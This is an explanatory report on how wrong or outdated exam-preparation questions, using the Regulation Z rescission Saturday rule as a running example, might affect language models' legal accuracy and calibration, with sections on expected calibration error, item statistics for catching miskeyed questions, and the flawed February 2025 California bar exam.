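# How wrong exam-preparation material in training data affects language models' knowledge of regulation and their calibration

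## Exam questions, answer keys and what calibration means

Exam-preparation material consists of practice questions, answer keys, explanations and study notes for people who have to pass a licensing or certification exam. Much of it is on open web pages. In the United States, for example, licensed mortgage loan originators must pass a national test of 120 multiple-choice questions, about a quarter of them on federal mortgage law. One flashcard for that test, Fatskills' *A 3 Day Right of rescission is given to any Borrower*, belongs to an online set of 628 review questions.

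Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large collections of text, which can include pages like these. Some of them misstate the law in the same confident tone that accurate pages use. Such material might make models less accurate on legal and regulatory questions. It might also make them too confident in their wrong answers, a separate problem that needs its own measurement. A developer worried about either effect would also need a way to find the faulty pages in the training data.

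### The parts of a practice question

Exam writers call a question an item. The stem sets out the facts and asks the question. The key is the option that the author marks as correct, and the distractors are the options meant to be wrong. Practice material usually adds a rationale, a short explanation of why the key is right. Here is an invented item:

> A homeowner refinances the mortgage on a principal residence with a new lender. The homeowner signs on a Thursday and receives all required notices and disclosures the same day. No federal holiday falls in the following week. When does the right to rescind the loan end?
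>
> A. Midnight on Saturday
> B. Midnight on Sunday
> C. Midnight on Monday
> D. Midnight on Tuesday

The right of rescission lets a borrower cancel certain loans secured by the borrower's home. It comes from the Truth in Lending Act, the federal law on disclosing credit terms, and the detailed rules are in Regulation Z. Under *§ 1026.23 Right of rescission* in the eCFR, the continuously updated online Code of Federal Regulations, the borrower has until midnight of the third business day after the last of three events: the signing, delivery of the notice of the right, and delivery of the main cost disclosures. In the example, all three happen on Thursday, so Friday is the first day that could count.

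The rest depends on the definition of a business day, and Regulation Z has two. Both appear in *§ 1026.2 Definitions and rules of construction*, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer credit. For most purposes, a business day is a day on which the lender's offices are open for substantially all of their business. For rescission, it is every calendar day except Sundays and federal legal holidays, so Saturday counts. The three days are Friday, Saturday and Monday, and the key is C.

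The CFPB confirms this count with an example in its official commentary, *Comment for 1026.23*. A loan signed on Friday 1 June can be cancelled until midnight on Tuesday 5 June, which is three business days only if Saturday counts. The CFPB also tells consumers explicitly, in *Can I change my mind after I sign the loan closing documents*, that "business days include Saturdays".

Each distractor matches a particular mistake. Counting Thursday as day one gives Saturday, counting calendar days gives Sunday, and assuming an ordinary working week, which skips Saturday, gives Tuesday. Suppose the question writer makes the last mistake, marks D, and prints this rationale: "The borrower has three business days. Saturdays and Sundays are not business days, so the period runs through Friday, Monday and Tuesday." A student could not spot the error from the wording. The item is then miskeyed, meaning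 that its marked answer is wrong.

The exam-preparation site EstatePass has conflicting answers on whether Saturday counts toward a borrower's three-day rescission period. In *Saturday and Sunday fall within a borrower's 3-day rescission period*, the marked answer, that the deadline moves to exclude weekends, is wrong. Its rationale cites section 125 of the Truth in Lending Act for the claim that Saturdays are not business days. EstatePass' *A borrower signs loan documents for a cash-out refinance on Tuesday* applies the rule correctly. The disclosures arrive on Wednesday, and the author counts Thursday, Friday and Saturday. Anyone who copied the whole site would collect both rules, in the same template and tone.

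Other publishers are also divided over whether Saturday counts. Open Exam Prep correctly counts it in an example with a Friday closing, marking the first day "Saturday (counts!)". Professionals also get this wrong. Tavares's *It Was a Good (Business) Day*, an explainer by a senior compliance consultant on the website of the banking-software company Temenos, incorrectly lists rescission among the purposes for which Regulation Z excludes Saturday. These few pages were chosen for their treatment of a single rule, so they don't show how common such errors are across exam preparation.

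### Four faults

A wrong answer key is the most visible fault in exam-preparation material and the easiest to check, because anyone who knows the law can compare the answer it marks with the correct one.

A right key with a wrong rationale is harder to catch. In EstatePass' *TILA's right of rescission applies to refinance transactions*, the borrower signs on a Monday and the marked answer is Thursday at midnight. That is correct, and so is the printed explanation. But an author who wrongly believed that Saturday never counts would have marked the same letter, because no Saturday falls inside the period. The signing day decides whether the false belief shows:

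| Signing day | Right ends at midnight on | Answer if Saturday is left out |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Thursday | Thursday |
| Tuesday | Friday | Friday |
| Wednesday | Saturday | Monday |
| Thursday | Monday | Tuesday |
| Friday | Tuesday | Wednesday |

A reviewer who checks only the keys would pass every Monday and Tuesday item, regardless of the rationale given. A student who learned the rule from one of those rationales would then get questions about the other three weekdays wrong, which is a systematic error rather than a random one. A language model could make the same error, because it learns from the rationale as well as the key.

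Material that was correct when written causes a different problem if the law later changes. A law making Juneteenth (19 June) a federal holiday took effect on 17 June 2021. Regulation Z takes its list of holidays from the federal statute, so the way business days are counted for rescission changed the same day. For loans already in progress, CFPB's *Truth in Lending (Regulation Z); Impact of the 2021 Juneteenth Holiday* (2021) applied the definition in force when the rescission period began to the whole period. A borrower who signed and received everything required on Thursday 17 June 2021 could therefore count Saturday the 19th and had until Monday to rescind. For a loan signed on Thursday 18 June 2026, the old list of holidays gives a Monday deadline, but the current one gives Tuesday because Friday the 19th no longer counts.

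A careful author could also mistake the holidays named in Regulation Z for a complete list. The definition names ten as examples and leaves out Juneteenth, which is included only through the cross-reference to the statute.

The remaining fault is a rule stated without its exception or its jurisdiction. On the Fatskills flashcard, the right to rescind belongs to "any Borrower who seeks to refinance their primary residence". Federal law exempts a refinancing by the original lender, except for any new money the borrower takes. In the CFPB commentary's example, a borrower who owes $50,000 refinances with the original lender for $51,000. If the extra $1,000 covers only refinancing costs that are not finance charges, the borrower has no right to rescind. The invented item specifies a new lender because otherwise C would be right for only some borrowers.

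The correct answer can also depend on jurisdiction. If the lender never delivers the required notice or disclosures, the federal right to rescind lapses three years after signing, or earlier if the borrower sells the property. The Massachusetts statute, *Security interest in property used as dwelling; rescission; liability; application*, sets the corresponding limit at four years. A flashcard that gives only "three years" is therefore correct for federal law but wrong for the Massachusetts statute.

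### Why regulatory questions invite these faults

Whether a regulatory answer is correct depends on conditions, such as place and date, that a two-sentence exam question tends to leave out. In arithmetic or anatomy, a correct answer mostly stays correct regardless of place and date.

Some mistakes may arise because related rules define the same term differently. Under eCFR's *Availability of Funds and Collection of Checks (Regulation CC)*, which governs how quickly banks must release deposited money, Saturday is not a business day, but it does count as one for rescission. An author who knows Regulation CC well could easily apply its definition to rescission, and the Saturday mistake plausibly starts this way.

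The correct answer to an exam question can depend on the date even when the law has not changed. In 2026 the Fourth of July fell on a Saturday, and many offices closed on Friday 3 July instead. *Compliance question* (2026), in ABA Banking Journal, a trade magazine for American bankers, considers whether that Friday counted as a business day for rescission. It points to the uniform definition, which does not depend on whether a particular bank or the post office is open. Under the regulator's commentary, the observed holiday is a business day and the actual holiday is not. For a borrower who signed on Thursday 2 July 2026, the three business days were therefore Friday, Monday and Tuesday. The flawed key, D, would have been right that week, although its rationale would still have been wrong.

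Some dollar thresholds go out of date every year. The Truth in Lending Act exempts certain consumer credit above a set amount, which the agencies adjust annually for inflation. The amount rose from $71,900 to $73,400 on 1 January 2026, according to CFPB's *Truth in Lending (Regulation Z)*, and will rise to $76,300 on 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *US agencies raise consumer credit and lease exemption thresholds* (2026). A flashcard that gave the threshold as $71,900 was correct until the end of 2025 and has been wrong since. If the flashcard is undated, neither a reader nor a program that collects text can easily tell which year's law it describes.

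### Pretraining and fine-tuning

A language model uses a very large set of adjustable numbers to predict what comes next in a text. In pretraining, the first stage, developers run the model over an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the training procedure adjusts the numbers to make the token that actually follows more likely. This adjustment does not directly depend on whether the text is true, so training on the flawed rationale makes "Saturdays and Sundays are not business days" slightly more probable in that context, just as it would for a correct sentence. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, for instance to make the model answer questions helpfully or specialise in law. Exam material can enter pretraining as stray web pages, or fine-tuning as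 a data set of questions with keys, where each item directly demonstrates how to answer. A fine-tuning set of a few thousand examples contains much less text that could contradict a wrong item than the pretraining data does.

### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. If only 60% are correct, the model is overconfident at that level. Calibration matters when people use a model's confidence to decide which answers to check. A compliance officer who reviews only the low-confidence answers will miss a wrong answer given with 95% confidence. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (Perrier, 2025) proposes a way to measure what a company can be taken to know when it relies on AI systems, and lists calibration error among the statistics a firm could use to show that such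 a system is reliable.

The usual summary statistic is expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts answers into groups of similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |accₖ − confₖ|

Here N is the total number of answers, nₖ the number in group k, accₖ the share of that group that is correct, and confₖ its average confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 questions on mortgage regulation:

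| Average confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |

The weighted gaps add up to an ECE of 0.09. Zero would be perfect calibration.

A model with a low ECE can still be inaccurate, and its confidence can still be uninformative. This model got 72 of 100 questions right. If it had given every answer a confidence of 0.72, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

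A more important limitation for flawed exam material is that ECE is an average, so it can hide a narrow fault. Suppose the ten wrong answers in the bottom row of the table all concern rescission periods that include a Saturday. The model has 95% confidence and zero accuracy on those ten questions, a gap of 0.95, while the ECE on the other ninety is about 0.04. In a test of 10,000 questions, getting all ten wrong instead of right, at unchanged confidence, would change the ECE by at most 0.001. A general benchmark could miss the damage entirely, so a useful test has to target the rules that the faulty material gets wrong.

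The form of the question also affects measured calibration. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, put 4,326 short factual questions to six language models, once as open questions and once with the correct answer shuffled among three wrong ones, and computed ECE over confidence bands 0.1 wide. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the ECE was 0.450 on the open questions and 0.037 with options. The smaller GPT-4o-mini went from 0.750 to 0.320. GPT-4o's accuracy roughly doubled with options, from 35% to 73%, and its calibration probably improved mostly because confidence that was far too high for the open questions suited the easier multiple-choice ones. Those models are old now, but a model can still look well calibrated on a multiple-choice licensing exam and be badly overconfident when a borrower asks the same question without the options.

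### Three measures of confidence

ECE needs a confidence figure for each answer, and testers have several ways of getting one.

Answer probability comes directly from the model's predictions. If the prompt ends where the option letter belongs, the tester can read off the probability of A, B, C and D. This takes little compute and is precise for multiple-choice items. It works less well for open answers, since equivalent phrasings such as "midnight on Monday" and "the end of the day on Monday" split the probability between them. It can also mislead when the model writes out its reasoning first. The reasoning has usually determined the answer before the model reaches the letter, so the probability is close to 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound.

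Agreement across repeated samples avoids some of this. Models normally choose each token with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs. If a tester asks the Thursday question twenty times and gets "Tuesday" eighteen times, the confidence is 0.9. The method needs no access to the model's internal numbers. However, it measures consistency, and a model that had thoroughly learned the Saturday mistake would answer "Tuesday" all twenty times.

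Verbalized confidence is the probability or degree of certainty that the model states in words or numbers, such as "I am 95% sure" or an unhedged "The right ends on Tuesday". It is the measure that ordinary users see. Because it is generated text, the model learned how to express certainty from the same sort of material that taught it the law. Rationales written in a flat, assured tone might therefore raise verbalized confidence without changing the other two measures. A model could give Tuesday a probability of 0.6, answer "Tuesday" in twelve runs out of twenty, and still tell the user that there is no doubt. Anyone who claims that bad exam material makes models overconfident has to specify which of these measures rises.

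### The missing experiment

Researchers could test the effect of wrong practice questions directly by training two copies of a model on the same text, except that one copy's practice questions would contain known regulatory errors. They could then compare the copies' accuracy and calibration on the affected rules and on neighbouring rules that the errors do not touch. There is no known published experiment of this kind.

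The case must therefore rest on indirect evidence. Research in psychometrics, the study of testing, estimates how often exam questions are faulty, but it examines the questions and the people who sit the exams rather than language models. Audits of legal questions and data sets show that errors reach material developers use, but not how those errors affect a model. Theoretical work predicts when a learner should adopt a false rule, under simplifying assumptions. Controlled training experiments come closest to establishing cause, but most use other subject matter, such as contradictory statements, scrambled labels, or bad medical or financial advice. Tests of deployed models measure confidence on actual legal questions but cannot identify the training material that caused a confident mistake.

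## How often exam questions and keys are wrong, and how examiners catch them

Research on faulty exam questions deals mostly with item-writing flaws, which are breaches of the guidelines for writing good questions. Examples are a vague stem, a distractor that nobody would choose, or a key noticeably longer than the other options. A question with such a flaw can still have the right answer marked. Adding "none of the above" to the invented rescission item, for example, would be a writing flaw, but the marked answer would still match the law. The version that marks Tuesday as correct is well written, but its answer misstates the law. The two kinds of fault therefore need separate counts, and those counts are very different.

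### Badly written questions

Writing flaws are common even when specialists write the exam. *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty* (Rush, Rankin and White, 2016) examined 1,925 questions that 50 faculty members at Kansas State University had written for third-year veterinary students. Two raters checked each question for 14 kinds of flaw. Only 28.8% of the questions had none, and 37.3% had more than one. The most common flaw was an awkward stem, such as a sentence to complete, which affected 29.4% of the multiple-choice questions. Implausible wrong options came next, at 22.9%.

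Other counts are closer to half. Pais, Silva and colleagues (2016), in *Do item-writing flaws reduce examinations psychometric quality?*, found flaws in 55.8% of 800 anatomy questions from a Portuguese medical school. *Reducing the Number of Distractors in Multiple-Choice Questions* found them in 47% of 198 pathology questions. In a dataset by Costello, Holland and Kirwan (2018), *Evaluation of MCQs from MOOCs for common item writing flaws*, about half of 204 questions from 18 open online courses were flawed. These percentages depend a lot on who judges the questions. The four raters in the anatomy study had an agreement on flaws of only 0.3 before they discussed their verdicts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

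Examiners worry that flaws might distort a question's difficulty (the share of candidates who get it right) or its discrimination (how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones). In the veterinary exams, students correctly answered 95% of the questions with an implausible distractor, compared with 80% of the others. Those questions also discriminated less well, scoring 0.09 instead of 0.20 on an index that compares the top and bottom 27% of the class. Many of the other flaws made no measurable difference. In the anatomy exams, flaws explained 2.8% of the variation in difficulty and 0.8% of the variation in discrimination, less than the part of the body the question covered.

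Those studies compare different questions, so a flaw might look harmless only because it occurred in questions on easy topics. Pham, Besanko and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the impact of specific types of item-writing flaws on student performance*, avoided this problem by writing 100 matched pairs of questions, one version with a flaw and one without, covering ten types of flaw. They split 263 medical students into two groups for a mock exam. One group got the flawed versions in the first half and the clean versions in the second, and the other group got the reverse. They lost two pairs to a transcription error, leaving 98.

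Average scores moved significantly in the predicted direction for four of the ten types. For example, making the right answer the longest option raised the share of correct answers from 62% to 66%. Putting the substance of the question in the options instead of the stem lowered it from 64% to 51%. Negative phrasing ("which of these is not...") made questions easier, although the researchers had expected it to make them harder.

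Pham and colleagues also compared difficulty and discrimination question by question and found no significant change for any flaw. This test was weak, though, because it had only about ten pairs per flaw. The standard error on difficulty was around 0.10, so a flaw would have had to shift the share of correct answers by about 20 percentage points to be detected. Pham and colleagues also cite earlier work in which 10–15% of the students who failed would have passed without the flawed questions.

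None of these percentages measures how many questions teach something false. Before their analysis, Rush and colleagues removed 20 questions with more than one right option and five with none. Those 25 questions were about 1.3% of the set, compared with 71% that had a writing flaw. The 71% is therefore a poor estimate of how much exam-preparation text misstates the law, because it mostly counts questions that are only badly worded.

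### Wrong keys at a medical school

The most detailed count of wrong keys comes from Siriraj Hospital's medical faculty in Bangkok. In *Detection of flawed multiple-choice questions in preclinical medical education*, Srisomsak, Sitticharoon and colleagues (2025) reviewed 14,238 questions from 236 exams over six academic years. After each exam, staff examined how students had answered and sent suspicious questions to the course director. A question counted as corrected only if the director confirmed the problem, which happened for 81 questions (0.6%).

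| Reason for the correction | Questions | Share of corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Several right answers | 38 | 46.9% |
| Wrong key | 33 | 40.7% |
| Points given for every option | 6 | 7.4% |
| Question removed | 4 | 4.9% |

The key therefore marked the wrong option for 0.23% of questions, or about one in 430. These errors were spread thinly, with a quarter of the exams needing at least one correction.

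The error rate is likely to be higher in regulatory practice material. Siriraj's questions came from a faculty that was teaching the subject at the time, and none of the 81 corrections involved a change in medical recommendations. Practice questions can stay online after the rules they describe have changed. The 0.6% also includes only errors that somebody noticed.

### Two statistics that expose a wrong key

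The Siriraj staff relied on two standard statistics, both of which need a record of how candidates answered. Item difficulty, written p, is the share who chose the marked answer:

p = (candidates who chose the key) / (candidates who answered the item)

The name is confusing, since a high p means an easy question, and it has nothing to do with the p-value in significance tests.

The point-biserial correlation measures whether the candidates who chose the key also did well on the exam as a whole:

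r_pb = ((M_p − M_q) / SD) × √(p × q)

M_p is the average exam score of the candidates who chose the key, and M_q is the average of those who didn't. SD is the standard deviation of the scores, and q is 1 − p. The result lies between −1 and +1. It should be positive for a sound question, because candidates who know the subject should be more likely to choose the right answer. A negative value means that the candidates who chose the key scored lower on the exam, on average, than those who didn't.

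Take the miskeyed version of the invented rescission item, which marks Tuesday instead of Monday. Suppose 200 candidates answer as follows, with scores that have a standard deviation of 10 and leave out this one question, so that they stay the same if the key changes:

| Option | Candidates | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| A. Saturday | 20 | 62 |
| B. Sunday | 20 | 62 |
| C. Monday (true answer) | 120 | 72 |
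| D. Tuesday (marked as the key) | 40 | 64 |

Only 40 of the 200 candidates chose the keyed answer, so p is 0.20. They scored 64 on average, and the other 160 averaged 69.5. The correlation is (64 − 69.5) / 10 × √(0.20 × 0.80), or −0.22. Most of the strong candidates knew that Saturday counts, chose Monday, and got no credit. If the examiner changes the key to C, p rises to 0.60 and the correlation to 0.44.

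Siriraj's software flagged any question with p below 0.25 or a negative correlation, and this question meets both criteria. So did 24 of the 33 Siriraj questions with a wrong key. In that group, on average, more examinees chose the true answer than the marked one, and the true answer correlated more strongly with exam scores.

### What the thresholds miss

The four removed questions had no usable statistics. Of the other 77, the two thresholds caught 66 (85.7%) and missed 11. The difficulty threshold, a p below 0.25, caught 62, while the correlation threshold, a negative correlation, caught only 39.

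Srisomsak and colleagues' breakdown by cause implies that ten of the 11 unflagged questions had several right answers. Strong candidates divide between the right options on such questions. Suppose 80 of 200 candidates choose the key and another 80 choose an equally correct option, both groups averaging 71, while the remaining 40 average 61. Then p is 0.40 and the correlation is 0.16, and neither value would get the question flagged. Staff found these cases only because they also looked at every question where the key wasn't the most popular choice, or where another option was about as popular.

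The thresholds did much better on plain wrong keys, catching at least 32 of the 33 that were found. Any error that both the thresholds and the staff missed isn't counted, so the true share caught may be lower.

Both would almost always miss a mistake that the strongest candidates share with the question's author. Suppose a popular preparation course teaches that Saturday is not a business day, and the most diligent candidates have taken it. 120 candidates choose Tuesday, the wrong key, and average 72 on the exam, while 40 choose Monday, the true answer, and average 64. The wrong key then has a p of 0.60 and a correlation of 0.44, the same values the right key had before, and the true answer looks like a distractor that attracts weak candidates. Item statistics can't detect this mistake because they measure whether the key agrees with the people who do well on the rest of the exam. The scenario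 is plausible, since professionals make the Saturday mistake too.

The statistics also flag questions that need no correction. *Low-Stakes, Growth-Oriented Testing in Large-Enrollment General Chemistry 1* reports that about 8% of the questions in a university chemistry bank had poor point-biserials, but a check of those questions found no consistent fault. Possible explanations include too few responses and misconceptions that many students shared. At Siriraj, too, some questions with slightly negative correlations needed no correction, so someone who knows the subject still has to look at each flagged question.

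Experts can also review questions before an exam, without response data. In *Utility of RAND/UCLA appropriateness method in validating multiple-choice questions on ECG*, a panel rated 100 questions on reading heart tracings in two rounds. Although two skilled cardiologists had written the questions, 23 needed changes, most often because more than one option was defensible. That rate is much higher than Siriraj's 0.6%, but the panel was judging whether questions could be improved, while Siriraj's course directors were deciding whether to change students' marks.

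The most common problem in both places was questions with several defensible answers. This is probably at least as common in legal questions, whose stems often omit the place or date.

### Test banks and flashcards without an examiner

Practice questions on the web usually come without response data, so an outsider cannot calculate p or the point-biserial. A developer could have language models answer the questions, but if the models had learned the same mistake, their answers would conceal it, just as the diligent candidates' answers did. Real licensing exams produce response data, but faulty questions can still reach candidates, as they did on the California bar exam.

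Studies of questions from outside real exams mostly look at how well the questions are written. Rush and colleagues cite a 1997 analysis of auditing test banks, the collections of questions that publishers supply with textbooks, in which 75% of the questions broke at least one writing guideline. Auditing is closer to regulation than anatomy is, but this figure is also a rate of writing flaws, not of wrong answer keys. *Envisioning the use of online tests in assessing twenty-first century learning* describes test banks as poorly secured and reports that about 200 students at the University of Central Florida admitted in 2010 to having seen one before a mid-term test.

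There is some evidence on whether questions written by learners are correct. Bates, Galloway and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the quality of a student-generated question repository*, examined 602 questions by first-year physics students in Edinburgh and rated 75% as high quality. To earn that rating, a question needed an answer that was "most likely" correct, but the researchers did not work through every solution, so the other 25% is not an error rate. The students had also taken a 90-minute class on writing good questions, which most people who post flashcards have not.

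In a study by Bottomley and Denny, summarised by Bates and colleagues, a class of 107 biomedical students wrote questions for one another. Over 90% of the questions were correct, and classmates who answered or commented on the incorrect ones identified about half of them. If the error rate was close to 10%, about one question in twenty had an error that no one in the class pointed out.

That figure is far from Siriraj's. In a set of 628 mortgage questions, a rate of 0.6% would mean about four faulty items, and a rate of 10% about sixty. Neither rate comes from legal material, and these studies don't show what rate to expect from a typical preparation site.

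Flashcards are even harder to assess. In *Design of Learner-Created Electronic Flashcards in Undergraduate Medical Education*, Rajpurkar, Barrison and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,179 cards from six widely used medical decks, the largest of which has 31,475 cards. They classified what the cards test and warn that experts may never have checked the content, but they did not measure how many cards are wrong. Two of the decks they downloaded in October 2022 dated from May 2018. Many regulatory cards of that age would be out of date.

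The nearest thing to a check on regulatory flashcards is CertFuel's *Quizlet for the SIE*, though CertFuel has an interest in the result because it offers competing study material. It criticises free cards for the Securities Industry Essentials exam, an entry-level test for the US securities industry. It points out that a set from 2021 will still give two business days for settling a trade, when the period has been one day since May 2024. It also looked at the five most viewed sets and reports finding the same error about Regulation T, the federal rule on buying securities with borrowed money, which it attributes to users copying one another's cards. This is weaker evidence than a study, but copying would matter for training data because one person's mistake could appear many times and look like independent agreement.

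Chatbots now write practice questions too. In *GenAI and Faculty Collaboration Support Feasible Development of Curriculum-Aligned Open-Access Board-Style Questions* (2025), subject experts rejected 17 of 100 chatbot-written anatomy questions, mainly for factual errors. Newer models probably do better, but unreviewed questions from older models may still be online.

### What people learn from wrong answers

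Experiments on human memory show that people can pick up a false detail just by reading it in a test. James and Storm (2025), in *Sorry, Am I Intruding?*, had students read passages about Joan of Arc and Machu Picchu and take a true/false test on them. One false statement was that Joan took a vow of silence, when in fact she took a vow of chastity. On a later fill-in test, students gave the false detail 19% of the time if they had seen the false statement after reading the passage, compared with 3% for facts that the true/false test had left out.

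In a second experiment, the students learned after each question whether the statement was true or false, and the figure was 15%. In a third, the feedback also gave the correct fact, and the figure was 4%. The exact differences warrant some caution because the experiments used separate groups of students and the final test came soon after the reading. Still, explaining the right rule appears to help far more than only saying that a statement is false.

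A miskeyed practice question does the reverse, because its feedback marks the false option as correct. In *Memory and truth*, Metcalfe and Eich (2019) tested something close to this. Columbia University students answered general-knowledge questions, rated their confidence, and then saw a word in red to memorise, which was sometimes the right answer and sometimes a plausible wrong one. At the end they were asked for the factually correct answer. Nobody told them which red words were false in experiments 3 and 4, but in experiment 5 they were told and also saw the true answer.

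| First answer | Word in red | Correct at the end, exp. 3 | Exp. 4 | Exp. 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | True | 99% | 95% | 97% |
| Right | False | 69% | 87% | 99% |
| Wrong | True | 56% | 42% | 63% |
| Wrong | False | 2% | 3% | 55% |

The bottom row is weak evidence of harm, because people who start out wrong and never see the right answer would mostly stay wrong anyway, and the experiments had no group without feedback for comparison. The harm is clearer among people who were right at first. False feedback cut their final accuracy from 99% to 69% in one experiment and from 95% to 87% in the other, though they tended to keep the answers they had been most confident about.

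When people were wrong, however, the more confident they had been in their answer, the better they remembered the word that replaced it, even when that word was also false. A candidate who is confidently mistaken about rescission could therefore replace one wrong rule with another.

Language models do not learn the way these students did, so the percentages cannot be applied to them. But the difference between the rows suggests that researchers who train a model on wrong items should control for whether it could answer the question correctly before training.

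## Errors found in bar exams, legal exam preparation and the datasets built from them

The February 2025 California bar exam, notorious mainly because its testing software kept crashing, is also an unusually well-documented case of faulty legal questions. The State Bar of California, which licenses the state's lawyers, had to explain its questions to the state Supreme Court, and the State Auditor later investigated how it had produced them. The documents from these inquiries include statistics on individual questions, which examiners rarely publish.

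### Who wrote the questions

California had long used multiple-choice questions from the National Conference of Bar Examiners, the nonprofit that develops the Multistate Bar Examination. The State Bar wanted to offer remote testing, partly to save money, but the Conference does not allow it. In August 2024 the State Bar therefore hired Kaplan, a test-preparation company, to write new questions. According to the California State Auditor's *The February 2025 Bar Exam* (2026), that left six months to write and check the questions, which can take the Conference up to three years.

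Kaplan wrote 117 of the 200 questions. Another 54 came from the State Bar's question bank for its First-Year Law Students' Exam. In October 2024 staff noticed that several required topics, including the Fourth Amendment, had no questions. They asked ACS Ventures, the consultants who handled the exam's statistics, to provide questions on those topics. ACS supplied the remaining 29.

The State Bar of California's *Request That the Supreme Court Approve Proposed Raw Passing Score*, a petition of April 2025, describes how ACS used ChatGPT. ACS wrote prompts for the missing topics and edited the chatbot's output into a standard structure. It left checking the law to the State Bar's reviewers. Admissions staff did not tell the State Bar's leadership that they were using AI, and the court learned of it only after the exam.

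### The 29 questions that did not count

The State Bar planned to score 175 questions and drop 25, but it dropped 29. ACS first removed 17 questions with negative discrimination, on which weaker candidates did better than stronger ones. It then removed eight more after comparing the remaining statistics within each subject. The last four were dropped because the State Bar's legal expert doubted their accuracy.

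| Source | On the exam | Negative discrimination | Other statistics | Legal doubts | Scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 117 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 100 |
| First-year exam | 54 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 48 |
| ACS, with AI | 29 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 23 |
| Total | 200 | 17 | 8 | 4 | 171 |

The AI-assisted questions did worse than the others. Six of the 29 (21%) had negative discrimination, compared with 11 of the other 171 (6%). ACS's analysis flagged 45% of the AI-assisted questions for at least one statistical problem, about three times the rate for the other sources, according to the Daily Journal's *AI-generated exam questions caused disproportionate problems, State Bar says* (2025). The AI-assisted questions that were kept had nearly normal statistics, but they exclude the six worst. All 29 came from the ChatGPT of late 2024, so they are weak evidence of what current models would write.

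Negative discrimination suggests that a key may be wrong but doesn't prove it. In 11 of the 17 cases, more candidates chose another option than chose the key. The most extreme was a Kaplan question on real property, where 8% chose the key and 68% chose a single other option. A wrong key would produce that pattern, but so would a correct key based on a rule that few candidates had learned. The State Bar's tables give the statistics but not the wording of the questions, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

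### Six questions that may misstate the law

Twelve days before the exam, the State Bar asked its legal expert for a final review of all 200 questions. The expert found six with potential legal inaccuracies and another 60 that needed small corrections to wording or grammar. The State Bar had already printed the exam and uploaded it to the testing platform, so candidates received all six questions unchanged. The State Bar later excluded the six from scoring. Two were among the eight that ACS had dropped for statistical reasons, and the other four appear in the table as "legal doubts".

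Four of the six came from Kaplan, two from the first-year exam and none from ACS. This review does not support critics' suspicion that AI had put bad law into the exam. The problems found in the AI-assisted questions were statistical.

By contrast, most of the six doubtful questions had passable statistics. All six had positive discrimination. On Kaplan's criminal law question, 90% of candidates chose the keyed answer, and the discrimination of 0.20 was about average for the exam. The Siriraj medical school's two thresholds would have flagged only one of the six. According to the California State Auditor, two of them had been among the best-performing questions in a trial the previous November. If the expert was right about the law, these are real examples of a mistake that item statistics don't reveal because strong candidates share it.

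However, the expert may have been wrong. The State Bar and the Auditor both describe the inaccuracies only as potential, and the same expert had approved four of the six in an earlier review, after making revisions. The exam's other reviewers, panels of mostly law-school staff and recently licensed lawyers, had found problems in 17 of the 29 questions that later went unscored. California had one expert for all seven subjects, while the National Conference of Bar Examiners uses two independent experts for each.

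One reviewer suspected legal problems in six of the 200 California questions, or 3%. That is five times the share that Siriraj corrected, but the figures are not equivalent because Siriraj counted only confirmed problems. The California exam decides who may practise law, yet it was given with these doubts unresolved, and most commercial practice questions probably get less review.

### The State Bar's defence

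The State Bar defended the questions mainly by citing the 0.89 reliability of the 171 scored questions. Reliability measures how consistently an exam ranks its candidates on a scale from 0 to 1, and the usual target is at least 0.80. The State Bar's executive director, Leah Wilson, also expressed "confidence in the validity" of the questions, according to Fortune's *California Bar admits it used AI to write questions* (2025). The California Supreme Court approved the scoring. Bloomberg Tax's *California Justices Accept Bar Exam Scoring Despite AI News* (2025) reports that the court remained concerned about how the questions had been drafted. It ordered a return to the Multistate Bar Examination for July.

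An exam can have a good reliability figure even if some of its answers are wrong. With all 200 questions included, the figure was still 0.87, so the 29 worst questions lowered it by only 0.02. That matters little for ranking candidates, whose scores depend on many questions. But someone learning the law from the questions learns a wrong rule from each wrong answer key, however good the other questions are.

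The State Bar also told the court that a legal expert had reviewed every question before the exam. The Auditor reported, however, that the only expert review of 23 questions was the final one, when it was too late to change anything.

Critics also objected that ACS had judged its own work. In ABA Journal's *Some of California's troubled bar exam was drafted by nonlawyers*, the law-school dean Martin Pritikin said this gave ACS an obvious incentive "to paint a rosy picture". The Auditor found that the arrangement created the appearance of a conflict, but did not report that ACS had skewed its results. ACS removed a larger share of its own questions than of anyone else's.

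### Errors in the official practice guide

The State Bar keeps live exam questions confidential, so they are unlikely to be in a model's training data. Its practice guide is public and contains 50 questions written by Kaplan, with answer keys and explanations.

The main complaint about the guide comes from two California law-school academics, Basick and Moran (2025), in *Bar exam blunders and the crisis the State Bar continues to ignore*. They sent the State Bar's trustees a seven-page letter with a nine-page appendix, which they say identified many questions with incorrect law or imprecise wording. They considered the guide still "rife with errors" after a revision in February 2025. Their article does not describe any particular misstatement of law, so the charge that many of the 50 questions misstate the law remains an allegation. Its detailed example concerns the scope of a practice question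 on criminal false imprisonment, a topic that none of the 1,991 released Multistate questions had tested.

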